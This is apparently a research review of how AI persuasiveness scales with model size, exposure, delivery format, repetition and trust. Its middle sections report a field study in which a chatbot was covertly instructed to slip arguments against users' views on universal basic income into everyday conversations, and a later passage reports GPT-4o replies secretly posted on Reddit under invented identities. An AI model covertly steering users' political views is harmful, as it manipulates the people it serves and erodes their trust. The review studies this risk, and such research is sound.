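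When the researchers put all three features into one statistical model, the features together accounted for 82% of the variance between studies. The disadvantage of one-shot messages also grew tenfold, to 0.49, and became significant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that most of the variation came down to model, format and topic. The list of studies shows why 12 estimates cannot support that conclusion:

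| Model | One-shot messages | Interactive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Politics (2), health (2), propaganda (1) | None |
| GPT-4 | Health (2) | Politics (2) |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | None | Politics (2), quiz (1) |

The numbers in brackets count estimates, and each entry in the table comes from a single study. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its messages were health stories and its conversations were political debates. To estimate the effect of format, the statistical model has to compare the two and correct for topic, mainly using the difference between GPT-3's messages on health and on politics. Any other difference between those studies, such as the personal data that GPT-4 received in some of the debates, becomes part of the estimated effect of format. Experiments that randomise format avoid this problem.

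The statistical model also has six coefficients, while the table has only seven combinations of model, format and topic. It could closely fit almost any set of averages for those combinations, so explaining 82% of the variance is unimpressive. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn of overfitting. One coefficient implies that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 relative to humans, by 0.22, but this is more likely an artefact than a sign that persuasiveness falls with scale.

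Even a precise gap between AI and human persuaders cannot be used to measure a scaling slope unless models of different sizes are compared with the same humans. Suppose a small model has an effect of 5 pp and is compared with ordinary participants who also manage 5 pp. A model ten times larger has an effect of 8 pp, but is compared with paid persuaders who also manage 8 pp. Both gaps are zero, although the scaling slope is 3 pp per tenfold increase in model size. The seven studies used different kinds of human persuaders, and at least one offered them incentives to succeed.

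### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most persuasion experiments pay people to read about or discuss a topic that the researchers have chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla instead built a general-purpose chatbot platform, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks, in August and September 2026:

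| Group | People | What they experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | A chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income when an opening arose |
| Overt | 632 | An ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey |
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot throughout |

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose UBI partly because politicians rarely discuss it, so they expected people's views to be unsettled. It also comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. The researchers told the stealth chatbot to add one or two sentences of argument at most once per conversation, and only where the sentences fitted.

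The stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069), which was significant only under the preregistered one-sided test. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. If the question about a payment of $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the shifts would have been 1 percentage point for the stealth chatbot and 21 for the overt conversation.

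After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention UBI. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggested topics on everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It often acknowledged UBI's benefits before criticising it, so a mention was not always an argument for the assigned side. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued that side.

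Limited exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it because of their assignment, a fifth of the overt effect. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect of each exposure for a factor of about five.

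One likely reason for that weakness is that the stealth messages were brief. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. The effect may also have faded before the survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099, although what people chose to talk about determined who was in this group.

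A covert instruction can have a larger effect when people are sure to discuss the topic. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk about social media. An instruction to stress its benefits moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with an instruction to be balanced. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10.

### Prior attitudes and the two models

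The overt conversation moved people who had supported UBI by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22. The stealth chatbot moved opponents slightly more (0.057) than supporters (0.022), probably because it had fewer natural openings to argue against UBI. Which group was easier to persuade therefore depended partly on how often each encountered the arguments.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effects varied with how far people's initial answers were from the middle of the five-point scale. The stealth effect did not. The overt effect fell by 0.078 standard deviations for each point further from the middle, but this fall was no longer significant when the researchers left out people who had started neutral. A ceiling effect cannot explain the fall, because the chatbot argued against people's existing views. The result is weak evidence that people with extreme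 views on UBI resist persuasion more. Distance from the middle measures how extreme their views were, not how certain they were.

The platform's default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model. Because participants chose their model and only 28% ever used Claude during the eight weeks, the field experiment can't show which was more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the models in a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people from the online panel Prolific. An overt conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the 0.26 difference is about 0.2, so Claude was probably more persuasive.

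That lead is weak evidence about scaling, because the models come from different developers and Claude's size is undisclosed. The survey shows that the size of the effect can depend heavily on who takes part. Overt conversations about the same policy were at least one and a half times as persuasive with the Prolific panel as with the voters in the field experiment, although the two surveys may have differed in other ways.

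### The slope across all users

Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller: people have to receive a message and then accept it. A survey experiment makes sure that participants receive it. Suppose that in everyday use only a share *q* of users have the persuasive conversation, and that nobody else is affected. Then

average effect across all users = *q* × (*a* + *b* × log₁₀(size))

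The slope across all users is *q* × *b*, so it shrinks in proportion to exposure. Applied to the slope of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute that Hackenburg and colleagues found in conversations, this gives:

| Share of users who have the conversation | Slope across all users (pp) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.59 |
| 60% | 0.95 |
| 44% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.08 |

As with receptive issues, the relative slope stays the same.

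This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that model size does not affect exposure. In simulated exchanges that gave the model an opening to discuss UBI, DeepSeek argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 and Claude in 53 of 60. If a small model reached 30% of users with an effect of 8 pp, and one with ten times the compute reached 35% with an effect of 9.59 pp, the average effect would rise from 2.40 to 3.36 pp. That gain is twice what a fixed share of 30% would produce. If people found larger models harder to draw into politics, exposure would fall with size and the slope would be flatter.

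It also assumes that people who have such conversations respond like survey participants. Velez and colleagues expect users who bring up politics themselves to be more politically involved and harder to persuade than other users.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the conversation is as persuasive as the one in the survey, but a brief aside about UBI was less persuasive. If covert delivery weakened every model's effect in the same proportion, the slope would shrink by the full ratio of 0.034 to 0.36, to about 0.15 pp. Nobody has tested this with models of different sizes, and a larger model might be better at persuading people with a short aside.

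Realistic values of *q* are hard to find. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The share of users who had such conversations could be higher. In the field experiment, mentions of UBI in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of users over eight weeks.

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The conversational slope fits this argument. At that slope, doubling an effect of 10.6 pp, the level assumed for frontier models of 2025, would take nearly seven tenfold increases in training compute, or about five million times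 as much. Reaching twice as many people would double the total effect with the same model.

### Attitudes and actions

Campaigns often want people to vote, donate or sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with a model about one of several real petitions and could then sign it with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

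The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

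These correlations are imprecise. With 15 conditions, the 95% interval is roughly −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight, it is −0.60 to 0.79. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 people, so the estimate of its effect on signing had a margin of error of around 4 points. That much noise could hide a moderate correlation.

The results for information are more convincing. In the second experiment, a prompt to supply facts about the issue was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. People's ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the effects on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

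A scaling slope for attitudes therefore may not hold for behaviour. If larger models change more minds partly because they supply more facts, and facts do little to make people sign, the slope for signing could be much flatter. If larger models are better at choosing a strategy for each person, it could be steeper. The experiments cannot show which is true, because they used commercial models of undisclosed size.

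The two slopes might also reflect effects on different groups of people. Effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and effects on behaviour among those who did. A ceiling on the attitude scale did not explain this pattern. A study that measures only attitudes could therefore miss much of a model's influence on supporters, who may need only encouragement to act.

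### Repetition and trust

The field experiment may understate how persuasive a real system could be. People use a familiar chatbot for months or years, and it could return to a topic many times. They may also trust it more than a chatbot they use once in a survey.

Velez and colleagues designed their experiment with this in mind. During the four weeks before treatment, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The stealth effect was larger among people who trusted the platform (0.060) than among those who did not (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings to bring up UBI were no more persuaded than others.

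However, this was a weak test of repetition, because participants in the stealth group had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. A company could make its chatbot raise a topic more often, but users might notice. Even at this low rate, the stealth chatbot seemed slightly more biased to its users than the ordinary one did, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

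Other studies show that people's relationship with a chatbot changes with use. Akbulut and colleagues found that people disclosed more to a model as they came to feel closer to it, though the study could not establish whether one caused the other. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% of participants' conversational behaviour over a month. This rise is consistent with growing trust, though people can agree during a conversation without changing their minds.

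Small cumulative effects are also hard to detect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (*Dynamic Persuasion*, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that detecting accumulation over several exposures would require an unrealistic number of respondents. The flat weekly results from the field experiment therefore do not rule out a slow build-up.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, raises a different objection, that ethical limits may keep researchers from measuring everything models can do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. When researchers from Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, sometimes under invented identities, its accounts reached the 98th percentile. The two tests used different measures,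 and people on that forum have asked others to argue with them, so getting them to read the replies was not a problem. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent weakness of AI persuasion in the world at large.

Repetition could make the scaling slope steeper or flatter. Suppose repeated conversations can move a person by at most 20 pp. Each one covers 10% of the remaining distance with a small model and 15% with a large one:

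| Conversations | Small model (pp) | Large model (pp) | Gain from size (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 19.2 | 1.7 |

The larger model's advantage grows at first and then shrinks as the small model catches up near the limit. An experiment with one conversation would not detect either change. Researchers could look for them in *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic for four weeks with one of four randomly assigned models. The data could show whether gaps between models widen with repetition, but not whether size is the reason, because each model came from a different developer.
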